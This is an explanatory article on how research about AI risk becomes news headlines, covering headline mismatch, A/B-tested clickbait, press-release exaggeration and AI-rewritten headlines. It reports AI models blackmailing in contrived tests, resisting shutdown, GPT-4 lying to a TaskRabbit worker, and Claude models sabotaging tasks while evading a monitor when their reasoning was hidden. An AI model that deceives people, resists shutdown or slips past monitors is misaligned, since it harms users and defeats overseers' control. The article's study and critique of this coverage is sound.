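# Headlines and article content in news coverage of AI risk

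## How a research finding becomes a headline

News coverage of AI risk deals with harm that artificial intelligence systems cause or might one day cause, from bad medical advice to a loss of human control over the systems. Some of it follows lawsuits, accidents and politics. Much of the rest follows research, especially experiments in which AI companies and outside laboratories look for signs that a model will deceive its users, break rules or resist a shutdown. Few people read the research papers. Most people who hear of a finding learn about it from an article, or only from the headline, after several people with different jobs have each shortened and reworded it.

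### The research behind the stories

Many of these experiments look for alignment failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a system misaligned if it has a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. An alignment failure is an instance in which the system acts against what its developers or users intended and lack of skill does not explain it. A chatbot that adds two numbers wrongly has made an ordinary error. But one user of an early version of a leading chatbot reported a message that included the words "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you", which nobody had intended it to produce. The same report says it is unclear whether such episodes foreshadow anything worse.

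Researchers also try to provoke such failures in contrived tests, which are artificial scenarios built to find out whether anything will make a model misbehave. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a critique from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a typical design. Researchers write a fictional scenario in which the model is an assistant at a company and is given a goal. The model then comes across information, also invented, that gives it an unethical way to reach the goal, such as an email revealing the extramarital affair of an employee who stands in the way.

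Results of this kind often appear in a system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model, including safety tests. The card is a company's account of its own product, and outsiders may have little else to judge by. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, examined how transparent and verifiable the reporting was and did not evaluate the models directly. An article has room for only a few of a card's results, and a headline for one. The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card runs to 319 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Even the plain-language summaries that Anthropic (2026), the maker of the Claude models, publishes for its cards are dense with results. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the company ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another AI model look for eight kinds of misleading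 behaviour; the new model did better than its predecessor on seven.

### Who writes what

Researchers produce the first text, which may be a paper, a system card or, when something has gone wrong in real use, an incident report. Its findings may be less settled than they look. Summerfield and colleagues reviewed work on "scheming", in which AI systems covertly pursue misaligned goals, and noted in July 2025 that much of it came out as blog posts or social media threads. As far as they could tell, none of the main papers they had cited as evidence had yet passed formal peer review. Reporters who cover such work on the day of release often rely on a text that no independent referee has checked.

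Communications staff or the researchers then write a press release or a post on the company's website for outsiders, and overstatement can start there. *Incongruent Headlines* (Chesney, Liakata and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Volvo, which headed a release "Volvo Cars to go all electric". In the text, Volvo promised only that every new model from 2019 would have an electric motor, and many would still have a petrol or diesel engine too. Reuters kept close to Volvo's wording, while a Swedish business paper reported that Volvo would stop developing cars with combustion engines.

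The reporter is supposed to catch this. *The Editors' Codebook* (2026), the handbook to the code that the British press regulator IPSO enforces, describes a newspaper that relied on a police press release to report as fact that a man had used blackmail. The charges listed in the release did not include blackmail. IPSO held the newspaper responsible, although the police had made the error. Similarly, reporting on AI often takes industry claims at face value, according to Nielsen in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*.

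Reporters often don't write their own headlines. *Science Writers and Headlines*, from the National Association of Science Writers (NASW), explains that in print a headline writer does this because the reporter doesn't know where the story will run or how much space it will have. The story may also move in a later edition and need a new headline. According to the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR), every print journalist will say "I don't write the headlines" at least once, and reporters rarely see the headline ahead of time. At NPR, the US public radio network, *The anatomy of an NPR headline* (Castillo, 2025) reports that the reporter usually drafts the headline and settles the final version with an editor. One NPR podcast host sometimes collects 40 to 50 candidates for an episode. A bad headline is therefore poor evidence that the reporter misunderstood the research, though reporters at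 some outlets do have a say in the headline.

One story can also carry several headlines. A radio item at NPR gets a plain title in the programme's rundown, and sometimes a more elaborate one for the website and social media. Chesney and colleagues found a British example in which the article's headline and its Facebook headline differed in substance. The *Independent* headlined the article "Sex will be made unnecessary by 'designer babies', professor says", but the link on its Facebook page read "Scientists have predicted the end of sex". The article reported one professor's belief that most children might be conceived in laboratories in as little as 20 years.

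That Facebook headline was on a card, the small box with a headline, a picture and perhaps a line of summary that appears when someone shares a link. Search results have a similar format. Newsrooms employ search and audience editors to write this text, but the platforms have begun to write some of it too, so a reader who complains to a newspaper about a headline may be complaining about words that nobody there wrote. CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026) reports that Google experimented with using a language model to rewrite headlines in search results, and that in January 2026 it made AI summaries of headlines its policy in Discover, the personalised feed in its smartphone app. One Discover headline, "US reverses foreign drone ban", promoted an article that reported the opposite. Google describes the Discover headlines as titles for "trending topics", and has no plans to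 extend the search experiment.

### Mismatch and sensational wording

A headline mismatch occurs when a headline's message is stronger than, weaker than or different from the article's. Chesney and colleagues call such headlines incongruent, and the British code warns editors against "headlines not supported by the text". Finding a mismatch requires reading the article as well as the headline. One example in *Incongruent Headlines*, from the *Express* website, is calmly worded: "Air pollution now leading cause of lung cancer". In the article, a scientist from the International Agency for Research on Cancer called outdoor air pollution "a leading environmental cause of cancer deaths", and another source pointed out that smoking has a much bigger effect. Because the headline left out "a" and "environmental", it presented one cause among several as the main one.

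A sensational headline is worded to arouse emotion, but it may still be accurate. "'I can blackmail you': chatbot threatens user" would be a lurid but fair summary of the incident in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The press regulator IPSO made the same distinction in 2016, when Buckingham Palace complained about the *Sun*'s front page "Queen Backs Brexit". IPSO accepted playful and hyperbolic headlines as a feature of tabloid journalism. It upheld the complaint because the *Sun* had stated as fact that the Queen had taken a position in the referendum, and nothing in the article supported that.

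Exaggeration is broader than a mismatch between headline and article. A claim is exaggerated if it is stronger than the one in its source, and this can happen at any stage between the experiment and the published headline. If a reporter overstates a paper's findings and the headline accurately summarizes the article, the headline matches the article but still misleads. NPR had a similar problem with understatement, when readers complained that a headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s nomination as health secretary was too gentle. NPR's Public Editor agreed, but found that the whole story was too soft and the headline matched its tone, so changing only the headline would not have fixed it.

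People also disagree about whether a headline misrepresents its article, so any figure for how common mismatches are depends on who did the judging. Rony, Haque and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Potential of the Large Language Models (LLMs)*, had three annotators judge 60 articles, chosen so that about half would have misleading headlines. All three agreed that 18 headlines (30 percent) were misleading. At least two thought so of 27 (45 percent), and at least one of 37 (62 percent). Political views can also affect these judgments. *Detecting Incongruity Between News Headline and Body Text* (2018) describes a survey of 100 online workers about suspect headlines from one conservative and one liberal outlet. Liberal participants found fewer mismatches at the liberal outlet, while the others rated the two about equally.

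### Forms of mismatch

Five forms matter most in coverage of AI. The examples in the table are invented.

| Form | Headline | Sentence in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger claim | AI agents sabotage the code they write | "One of the six agents inserted a fault, in 3 of 200 runs." |
| Dropped condition | AI copies itself to escape shutdown | "In a simulated company with no real servers, the model issued a copy command." |
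| Stress on a secondary point | New AI model helps write scam email | "The model refused 596 of 600 harmful requests, the best result so far." |
| Intention ascribed to a machine | AI plotted to hide its mistakes | "The summary left out two failed tests, and the researchers do not know why." |
| Question that the article answers with no | Is your AI assistant spying on you? | "The auditors found no sign that the assistant sent recordings to anyone." |

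The air pollution headline makes a stronger claim than the research finding. AI stories do the same when they report one model's behavior as the behavior of "AI" in general, or when they describe something a model did in a few runs out of hundreds as something it usually does.

Medical headlines can omit a study's conditions in a similar way. Triunfol and Gouveia (2021), in *What's not in the news headlines or titles of Alzheimer disease articles?*, discuss headlines that omit that a study used mice. Mice do not naturally develop Alzheimer's disease, and scientists have built around 200 rodent models to imitate it. Readers who are not told about the mice will assume that the study involved patients, just as readers who are not told that a company was fictional will assume it was real and mistake a test for an actual event.

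Misplaced emphasis is harder to catch, because every word of the headline can be correct. Rony and colleagues cite "Hot tea linked to increased risk of esophageal cancer". The study found that link, but the article attributed the danger to the temperature of the drink. Someone who switched from very hot tea to very hot coffee because of the headline would not have lowered their risk.

*AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) measures how far a sentence treats a technical system as a person. A language model estimates which pronoun would best replace the word for the system, such as "the algorithm". The score is the logarithm of the probability of "he", "she" and similar words divided by the probability of "it" and similar words. At zero the two are equally likely, and at 1 a human pronoun is about 2.7 times as likely. The average score was higher in 13,719 headlines (with their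 opening lines) from articles citing computer science and statistics papers than in the papers' abstracts. Verbs typical of high-scoring news sentences included "hire", "beat" and "fool". The score covers all human-like wording, not only wording that implies intention, and headline writers did not introduce all of it. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025), using an adapted version of the measure, found such wording in 48 percent of abstracts on large language models by December 2024.

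Editors can suggest a claim without asserting it by using a question or quotation marks, which makes the headline easy to defend. Tobitt (2025), in *Two Birmingham Live headlines 'actively misleading' says IPSO*, reports on a news site that ran a headline promising pensioners an update on free bus passes "being 'scrapped' by Labour". In the article, a Labour spokesperson denied any such plan. The publisher argued that the quotation marks signalled speculation and that people should read a headline together with its article. IPSO, the press regulator, rejected both arguments and found that the text did not support the headline but "served to correct" it.

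### Why the conditions matter

"The model did X" and "the model did X in a test built to produce X" support different conclusions. The first suggests that X happens in ordinary use and that people may already be exposed to it. The second shows that the model will produce X in at least one situation, perhaps a very unusual one. Summerfield and colleagues describe this as the difference between capability, what a system can do, and propensity, what it tends to do without instruction. They note that, according to the blackmail experiment's own supplementary material, the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The result therefore reveals little about how often a model would attempt blackmail in an office.

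Some critics argue that much of what makes these results frightening is the scenario used in the test. In some shutdown experiments, the model is told both to complete its tasks and to switch itself off, and it sometimes follows the first instruction. These critics say a model told to recommend dessert A, and also told that dessert B is better, would be similarly inconsistent, but that result would not make headlines.

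Staged results can still be informative, just as car makers learn about their cars by crashing them on purpose. One of the deception studies that Summerfield and colleagues criticise described itself as an "existence proof", a modest but useful claim that deception can occur, and did not estimate how likely it is. Summerfield and colleagues themselves do not consider scheming by future models impossible or even unlikely.

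The number can also depend on the test conditions. Anthropic gave its models an ordinary assignment and tested whether they could also do something harmful, such as install a backdoor in a computer system, without an automated monitor catching them. When the monitor could read the model's written reasoning, Claude Haiku 5.5 almost never succeeded. With the reasoning hidden, it succeeded 6 percent of the time on one test, and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 49 percent of the time. The headline "Claude gets away with sabotage half the time" would be based on a real figure, but it wouldn't tell readers that the figure came from one model on one test, with the model's reasoning hidden from the monitor.

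Details like these are easily lost before a finding reaches readers. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-4 described an episode in which the model tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, and pretended to be a blind person so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The story later reached the *New York Times*. According to Summerfield and colleagues, accounts of the episode often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model could not. The prompts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researcher also hinted at the lie.

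## Why headlines come out stronger than the stories under them

A headline about the TaskRabbit episode could mention that a researcher helped, but a version without that detail may get more clicks. Unlike print editors, who can only guess at the difference, online editors can measure it, and some use those measurements to choose their headlines.

### How a headline test works

The usual method is an A/B test, in which software randomly shows people different versions of something and records what they do. The best-documented examples come from Upworthy, a US website that became hugely popular around 2013 with clickbait, headlines that make readers curious but leave out what they need to know. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) reports that editors there commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story and then tested the most promising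 ones.

*Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments that each tested different headlines for one article on the homepage. Each visitor saw one of the headlines, chosen at random. Software logged every showing and every click, and the click rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of showings. Because the article stayed the same and headlines were assigned at random, a large enough difference in click rates had to come from the wording, provided the picture also stayed the same. In one pair, the click rate was 12.3 percent for one headline and 5.5 percent for the other. Rates that high were rare, and the average was 1.39 percent.

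Suppose an article reports that one AI model switched off its monitoring software in 12 of 200 runs of a simulated office job. An editor tests four headlines for it and shows each one 3,500 times. That is a realistic number. Based on figures in *LOLA* (2024), a paper on methods for testing headlines, Upworthy's tests averaged about 15,700 showings, usually split between about four headlines. The results below are invented.

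| Headline | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI model disabled its monitor in 6% of simulated runs | 46 | 1.31% |
| AI model sometimes disables its monitor in tests | 49 | 1.40% |
| AI model disables its monitor | 51 | 1.46% |
| AI is switching off its safety monitors | 54 | 1.54% |

The editor keeps the winning headline, "AI is switching off its safety monitors", which leaves out that only one model did this, at a low rate and in a simulation. Nobody in the newsroom set out to exaggerate. The headline got only eight more clicks than the most careful one, a difference that could easily be luck.

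Over many stories, chance differences between headlines average out and a small real advantage adds up. In a hypothetical newsroom, each story gets two draft headlines, each equally likely to be careful or strong. Readers click on careful headlines 1.40 percent of the time and on strong ones 1.54 percent of the time, a tenth more often. If each draft is shown 3,500 times, a strong one beats a careful one in about 69 percent of the tests between the two. About 59 percent of the first month's winning headlines are therefore strong. If editors then write each month's drafts in the same mix as the previous month's winners, the strong share of winners rises to about 68 percent in the second month and 88 percent in the fifth.

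Something similar may have happened to headlines in general. *The evolution of online news headlines* (Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) tracked about 40 million headlines from English-language outlets over two decades. The headlines grew longer and more negative at both tabloids and quality papers, and on most measures came to resemble Upworthy's. Nickl calls this "cultural selection" and says in *Journalism*, the Max Planck Society's public summary of the study, that writers and readers may not notice it. The trend fits the arithmetic above but doesn't prove that headline testing caused it. The summary lists cheaper production and a general change in style among the possible reasons.

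### What the Upworthy tests showed

Robertson and colleagues used Upworthy's archive to test whether negative words attract clicks. They settled their hypotheses using a small part of the data before they received the rest, which came from 22,743 experiments run between January 2013 and April 2015. They then removed experiments with only one headline, which left 12,448 experiments containing 53,699 headlines. These headlines had appeared more than 205 million times and drawn about 2.8 million clicks.

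A program used a standard dictionary to count positive and negative words in the headlines. The most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful". The researchers then compared headlines for the same story, adjusting for length and complexity. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, and each positive word lowered it by about 1 percent. These are relative changes, so one more negative word would raise a click rate of 1.39 percent to about 1.42 percent.

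An advantage of 2.3 percent is much smaller than the 10 percent in the invented example. The strong draft would win only about 55 percent of the tests against a careful one, and strong headlines would make up about 61 percent of the total in the fifth month. A single test on a few thousand readers would almost never reveal a preference this small, though years of testing could still shift a newsroom's style.

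Robertson and colleagues had predicted that words associated with fear and anger would attract clicks, but fear words slightly reduced clicks, anger words had no clear effect, and sadness words slightly increased them. These results are surprising, especially for anyone who thinks AI headlines are frightening because fear attracts readers. The researchers suggest that people may share alarming stories in public more readily than they open them in private. They also sorted the stories into topics such as entertainment, parenting, and government and the economy, but not technology, so we can only guess how Upworthy's readers would have treated a story about a deceptive chatbot.

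Researchers later found a fault in the archive that may have spoiled the randomization in 22 percent of the tests. Matias (2024), who helped publish the archive, explains that a colleague noticed experiments in which some headlines had appeared more often than others. The likely cause was a cache, a service that stores ready-made copies of a web page. Between June 2013 and January 2014, it probably showed everyone the same headline until the stored copy expired, and then showed everyone the next. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results, as did Gligorić and colleagues, who had also found that negative emotion words raised click rates.

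Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, reproduced both main results from the same data. They then used two large language models instead of the dictionary to judge headlines by their meaning. Negative headlines still got more clicks, but positive ones no longer got fewer, so the earlier result for positive words may depend on how Robertson and colleagues counted them. Another analysis of the archive, *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, estimates the gain in clicks at 4.3 percent for headlines with negative language alone and 9.9 percent for those that also mention group identities.

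All of this evidence comes from one website, which readers had chosen for its viral stories. In *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online*, which covers more than 150,000 headline tests on 398 news platforms, negative wording had no effect on average. It helped on some platforms and hurt on others, and differences in content did not explain why. Five further experiments with 8,369 people suggest that the reader's purpose matters. People who wanted credible news saw negative language as an attempt to manipulate them and were less inclined to read on. For people who wanted entertainment, the same language could make a headline more appealing.

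This is the best reason to doubt that "negativity sells" holds everywhere. A science magazine that tested its headlines might find that its readers prefer careful ones. The mechanism in the worked example would still operate there, but it would make the magazine's headlines more careful.

Negative wording is also not necessarily exaggeration. The Upworthy studies counted words or rated tone, and did not check headlines against articles. Soroka and Wlezien (2026) argue in *Negativity and Misinformation* that a bias towards the negative accounts for a substantial part of the long-standing inaccuracies in news, and illustrate this with over 20 years of American television coverage of unemployment. Their evidence concerns whole broadcasts, so it only indirectly supports a link between negativity and exaggeration in headlines.

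### What clickbait costs

An outlet that selects for clicks may lose reactions and comments. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak, 2025) examined 6.1 million Facebook posts by 97 news organizations in six countries. Negative posts drew about 15 percent fewer reactions, such as likes, and about 13 percent fewer comments, with no clear difference in sharing. The study was observational, and negative stories may differ from the rest in ways other than wording. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* found that negative articles were shared more, although the size of the effect varied by news site and platform.

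There is less evidence on trust, and the results vary with the kind of clickbait. The Engaging News Project compared traditional headlines with two common alternatives, questions and headlines that hint at something the article will reveal. People thought less of the question headlines and had lower expectations of the stories under them, while the hinting headlines did no measurable harm. An editor who writes "Is your AI assistant spying on you?" may therefore lose some goodwill before anyone opens the article.

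Doubt about the claim itself may not last, however. PsyPost describes five studies of headlines with sensational openings, in which people found related arguments less believable at first but later believed them more. The researchers think people remember a headline's claim longer than they remember why they distrusted it. If so, an exaggerated headline immediately makes readers trust the outlet less, but they may still come to believe the claim.

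Upworthy's history suggests that its style of headline becomes less effective over time. Its later headlines drew lower click rates than its early ones, possibly because readers had grown used to the style, according to Robertson and colleagues. In November 2016 Facebook announced that it would change its recommendation algorithm to curb clickbait.

### Space, search and company announcements

Print headlines have little space, and a condition such as "in a simulated company" takes up four words, which may be half the headline. Lack of space is a weaker reason to drop the condition online, where editors usually have room for it. Online headlines have grown longer, and Upworthy's longer headlines got more clicks than its shorter ones.

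Headlines also have to work for search engines. According to CJR, editors who handle search engine optimization have to satisfy Google's guidelines while keeping to the newsroom's own style. They need the words that people type into the search box. For a story about a safety test, those words are likely to include the model's name and perhaps "blackmail" or "shutdown", but much less likely to include "simulated".

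Reporters on AI also depend heavily on the companies they cover. The developer decides when to release a system card and which results go into its summary. A reporter with a few hours to file cannot read the whole card closely or rerun the tests, and will tend to start from the results the company chose. The company's announcement may already overstate those results, and some critics accuse AI companies of profiting from alarm. When an editor tests four headlines, all four may rest on the same overstatement, and the test measures only which one readers click on.

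### Headlines that machines write

Since late 2024, software has been rewording headlines after newsrooms publish them. That December, an Apple feature that used AI to condense iPhone notifications produced the alert "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" under the BBC's logo. Mangione, the man accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had not shot himself. The feature also turned a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister into "Netanyahu arrested" (Willison, 2024). Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) describes other false alerts under the BBC's logo that Luke Littler had won a darts final that hadn't started and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

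The BBC complained in December, and Apple did not respond until January 2025. It first promised an update that would make the role of AI clearer. Critics thought this inadequate because labelled alerts could still be false, and Apple then switched the summaries off for news and entertainment apps. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that an Apple spokesperson called them "temporarily unavailable". According to Silicon Republic, Apple planned to bring the summaries back in italics, warn users that the feature was still in testing and might make errors, and let them turn it off for individual apps.

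Google began replacing headlines in Discover in late 2025. Android Authority (2025) reported on December 3 that Google had described this as a "small UI [user interface] experiment". Some of the results show how easily shortening a headline can change its claim. The Decoder cites an article about an AMD graphics card that had outsold a whole series of Nvidia cards at one German retailer, which Google headlined "AMD GPU tops Nvidia". The technology site Ars Technica had warned readers not to expect Valve's Steam Machine to be priced like a games console. Google changed this to "Steam Machine price revealed", although the article revealed no price and Google tells publishers to avoid clickbait in Discover.

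Google kept the feature after the test. Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) found in January that the new headlines still often misrepresented the stories.

In a search results experiment that The Verge reported in March 2026, Google rewrote one of the technology site's own headlines, which had joked that Microsoft was renaming Copilot in typical Microsoft fashion. The new version read "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again". Google told CJR that a language model had taken the new wording from text on the article's page, and that it wanted titles to match people's searches more closely. SEO editors already tailor headlines to searches by hand, but they can check a new headline with the reporter before it goes out. Google plans to run similar experiments.

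People who ask an AI assistant about the news may not see the publisher's headline at all. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, organized an audit of such answers. For the resulting report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 media organizations in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about current events, and journalists assessed the answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. The most common problem was poor sourcing, which affected 31 percent and included cases in which an assistant credited a news organization with a false claim it had never made. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, compared with less than 25 percent for each of the others.

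The assistants were already improving by the time of the new audit. An earlier BBC study from February 2025 found significant problems in 51 percent of answers to questions about the BBC's own news, while the comparable part of the new audit found them in 37 percent, according to ASIS International. The EBU (2025) called for continued independent monitoring because the products change so quickly, and urged regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity.

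The *New York Times* reported in April 2026 that one in ten answers in AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results, was incorrect. The 45 percent in the EBU's earlier audit also includes answers that were accurate but badly sourced, so we cannot tell from the two figures how much the technology improved in between.

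## How often headlines overstate science news, and where the overstatement starts

To find out how often headlines exaggerate, researchers compare the study, the press release, the article and the headline, and record how strongly each one states the same finding. This is a form of content analysis, in which coders sort many texts into categories fixed in advance. The work is slow, and most researchers who have done it have studied health news. Those studies are still the best evidence on how common overstatement is and where it starts, though AI news differs from health news in some important ways.

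### The headlines of a German medical journal

*Causal interpretation of correlational studies* (Buhse, Rahn and colleagues, 2018) examined the online news section of *Deutsches Ärzteblatt*, the German Medical Association's official journal for doctors. The section published 1,087 reports on medical research between April 2015 and May 2016. The researchers drew reports at random and kept those whose headline linked two things, such as vitamin C and cataracts. The final sample contained 176 reports and the studies behind them, with press releases for 100 of these.

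Many of the studies were observational, meaning scientists recorded how people lived and what happened to them but did not assign anyone to a treatment. Such a study can show that people who eat more fruit have fewer heart attacks, but not by itself that the fruit is the reason, because those people may be better off in other ways too. The coders therefore rated each text on a five-step scale for how firmly it stated that one thing causes the other. The examples are translated headlines from the journal.

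| Step | Example | Headlines | Article texts | Study conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Neutral | Study investigates memory loss by statins | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 2. Association | England: More birth complications on the weekend | 6 | 25 | 64 |
| 3. Conditionally causal ("might", "could") | Breastfeeding could prevent middle ear infections | 17 | 43 | 32 |
| 4. "Can" cause | Diet can help prevent hypertension after gestational diabetes | 8 | 28 | 8 |
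| 5. Unconditionally causal | Fresh fruit prevents cardiovascular diseases and death | 137 | 76 | 72 |

Two coders worked independently and almost always agreed. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when coders agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, was 0.95 for the headlines and averaged 0.97 for the other texts. With a third coder, who had misunderstood an item in the instructions, it was 0.69 for the headlines. The coders were answering a narrower question than whether a headline is misleading, on which the three annotators in the study by Rony and colleagues often disagreed. Even the narrower question left some doubt, as all three German coders put "Coffee drinkers live longer" on the top step, but a member of the team later read it as describing only an association.

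The headline and text made equally strong claims in 97 of the 176 reports, or 55 percent. The text was weaker than the headline in 68 reports and stronger in 11. In one of those 11, the report on weekend births, the headline mentioned only more complications, but the text said an estimated 770 children a year die in England because they were born on a weekend. The 137 reports with flatly causal headlines included 65 of the 68 with weaker text. For example, the article headlined "Fresh fruit prevents cardiovascular diseases and death" expressed doubt that fruit alone explained the difference.

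The coding rules make this gap look wider than it would to many readers. Some texts began with a causal claim and weakened it later, and the coders classified these by their weakest statement. If an article's first paragraph repeats the headline's claim that fruit prevents heart disease, and its ninth paragraph calls the link an association, the coders would put the headline on step 5 and the article on step 2. A reader who stopped after the first paragraph would notice no mismatch. The rule is reasonable for testing whether an article contains the information that would correct its headline, but a rule based on the opening paragraphs would have produced fewer mismatches.

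The distinction between the top two steps also affects the count. In 22 of the 65 softened reports, the text only went from "prevents" to something like "can prevent", and Buhse and colleagues concede that "can" is ambiguous. Merging the two steps reduces the number of texts that are weaker than their headlines from 68 to 46, or from 39 to 26 percent of the sample.

Headlines overstated the original study's conclusions in 45 percent of the reports, and article texts did so in 31 percent. Much of the overstatement was therefore already in the article, and the headline added to it. However, 25 article texts were more cautious than the study's conclusions, compared with nine headlines.

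Some of the studies also overstated their own findings. Of the 137 flatly causal headlines, 67 matched an equally flat conclusion in the study. But only 52 of the 137 were based on randomized controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment and a causal conclusion can be justified. So at least 15 headlines accurately repeated a causal conclusion that the study's design could not support.

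### Exaggeration in the press release

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected all 462 health-related press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 about published studies, along with the research papers and 668 news stories. Coding one release with its paper and its news stories took three to four hours.

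The coders looked for advice to readers, causal claims based on observational studies, and conclusions about people drawn from research on animals, cells or computer simulations. They counted a press release or news story as exaggerated if it went further than the paper. For causal claims, they coded a story's title and first two sentences together and recorded the strongest claim, so their figures, unlike the German ones, can't be used to measure how much the headline alone added.

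Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) replicated the earlier study using 348 press releases that the same universities issued in the first halves of 2014 and 2015. This time two people coded every text. The table gives both sets of results, in percent except for the last column.

| Type and period | Releases that exaggerated | News stories that exaggerated after an exaggerated release | News stories that exaggerated after other releases | Odds ratio |
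|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claims, 2011 | 33 | 81 | 18 | 20 |
| Causal claims, 2014–15 | 27 | 82 | 16 | 24 |
| Animals to people, 2011 | 36 | 86 | 10 | 56 |
| Animals to people, 2014–15 | 21 | 72 | 9 | 27 |
| Advice, 2011 | 40 | 58 | 17 | 6.5 |
| Advice, 2014–15 | 51 | 49 | 60 | 0.7 |

In 2011, 81 percent of news stories were exaggerated when the press release contained an exaggerated causal claim, compared with 18 percent after other releases. Exaggeration was therefore 4.5 times as likely after an exaggerated release. The odds ratio is much larger, roughly 20, because it divides odds of 81 to 19 (about 4.3) by odds of 18 to 82 (about 0.22). A headline that reported this ratio as "20 times as likely" would overstate the finding.

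For causal claims, the percentages imply that about seven in ten exaggerated news stories followed a press release that was already exaggerated. Reporters or editors seem to have introduced the overstatement in the others. Sumner and colleagues assign most of the responsibility to the scientists rather than to press officers, who usually draft releases with the scientists and need their approval.

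The replication confirmed the pattern for causal claims and for animal research, but not for advice. Bratton and colleagues suspect that this was because of how they defined advice. If a study linked chocolate to a lower risk of disease and the press officer added a warning not to eat too much, the coders had to count the warning as exaggeration because it wasn't in the paper. For animal research, the share of exaggerated releases fell from 36 to 21 percent, probably because most of the universities had since signed an agreement to be open about animal research, which committed them to mentioning the animals in their press releases.

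The universities didn't clearly get more coverage by exaggerating. In 2011, 57 percent of the releases with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one news story, compared with 50 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the replication, the figures were 57 and 56 percent. However, in a Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues discuss, exaggerated releases were about 1.5 times as likely to make the news.

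The German results fit this pattern less well. Of the 78 headlines that stated causation without qualification and for which Buhse and colleagues had a press release, only 32 went with a release that was equally unqualified. The coders again classified releases by their weakest statement, which explains some of the difference. But when they compared headlines with the releases' headlines alone, just 49 percent matched in strength, so this journal's headline writers often chose a different strength than the press office had.

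### Why the association does not prove the cause

A study that only observes press releases and news coverage can't establish that exaggerated releases cause exaggerated news, just as an observational study can't establish that eating fruit prevents heart attacks.

Something else might cause the exaggeration in both the press release and the news story. Suppose a paper reports a correlation between stress and drinking, and its discussion section hints several times that stress drives people to drink. A press officer and a reporter could each read the paper and write "stress makes people drink", even if the reporter never opened the release. An enthusiastic scientist who talks to both could have the same effect. And everyone may be tempted to overstate some findings, such as those on chocolate.

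The releases probably have some influence, since they come out before most of the coverage and reporters clearly use them. Bossema, Burger and colleagues (2019), in *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news*, report that 64 percent of the British news stories copied a quotation from the release. But copying a quotation doesn't prove that the reporter also copied the strength of the claim. Testing that requires changing the wording of releases and comparing the resulting coverage, which some researchers have since done.

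Bossema and colleagues' main result has the same weakness. They combined the British stories from 2011 with 185 Dutch ones from 2015 and found that 13 percent of stories quoting an outside expert exaggerated a causal claim, compared with 28 percent of the rest. But only 46 stories quoted an outside expert, and six of those exaggerated, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. A reporter who has time to call an independent scientist probably also has time to read the paper, and may work for a more careful newsroom. New quotations in general, most of which came from the study's own researchers, made no difference to how often stories exaggerated.

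### Teaching software to find mismatches

Researchers can't spend hours on every story, so computer scientists have tried to automate the comparison between headline and article. Software that learns this task from examples needs many mismatched headlines, and no large collections of them existed. In *Detecting Incongruity Between News Headline and Body Text*, Yoon, Park and colleagues (2018) created mismatched examples from more than 4 million South Korean news articles.

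Their program inserted one or more paragraphs from another article into an article without changing its headline, then labeled the result a mismatch. The inserted text always made up less than half of the article. Park, Kim and colleagues (2020) describe a browser tool built on this work in *BaitWatcher*, and explain that the inserted paragraphs came from articles on similar topics. Otherwise the software could have detected mismatches just by noticing a paragraph about football in a story about an election. The training set contained 1.7 million articles, half of them altered and half left unchanged as examples of headlines that fit.

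The most accurate model reads the headline and each paragraph and turns each into a list of numbers that represents its content. It then merges the lists for the paragraphs into one list for the whole article, with more weight on the paragraphs that matter most for judging the headline. If h stands for the headline's list and b for the article's, the mismatch score is

σ(hᵀMb + c)

where M is a grid of weights and c a constant, both of which the software learns from the examples. The function σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1, and a score close to 1 means that the headline probably doesn't fit. Another version of the model scores the headline against each paragraph separately and keeps the highest score, because a single foreign paragraph is enough to make a mismatch.

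The best model classified 90.4 percent of the manufactured test articles correctly. The researchers also gathered 232,261 real news articles from early 2018, but the random samples they read contained too few mismatches to measure the model's accuracy on real news, so they read the articles with the highest scores instead. With the paragraph-by-paragraph version, all of the top 25 were real mismatches, and so were 82 percent of the top 250. Those 250 were only about 0.1 percent of the total, and we don't know how many mismatches the model missed among the rest.

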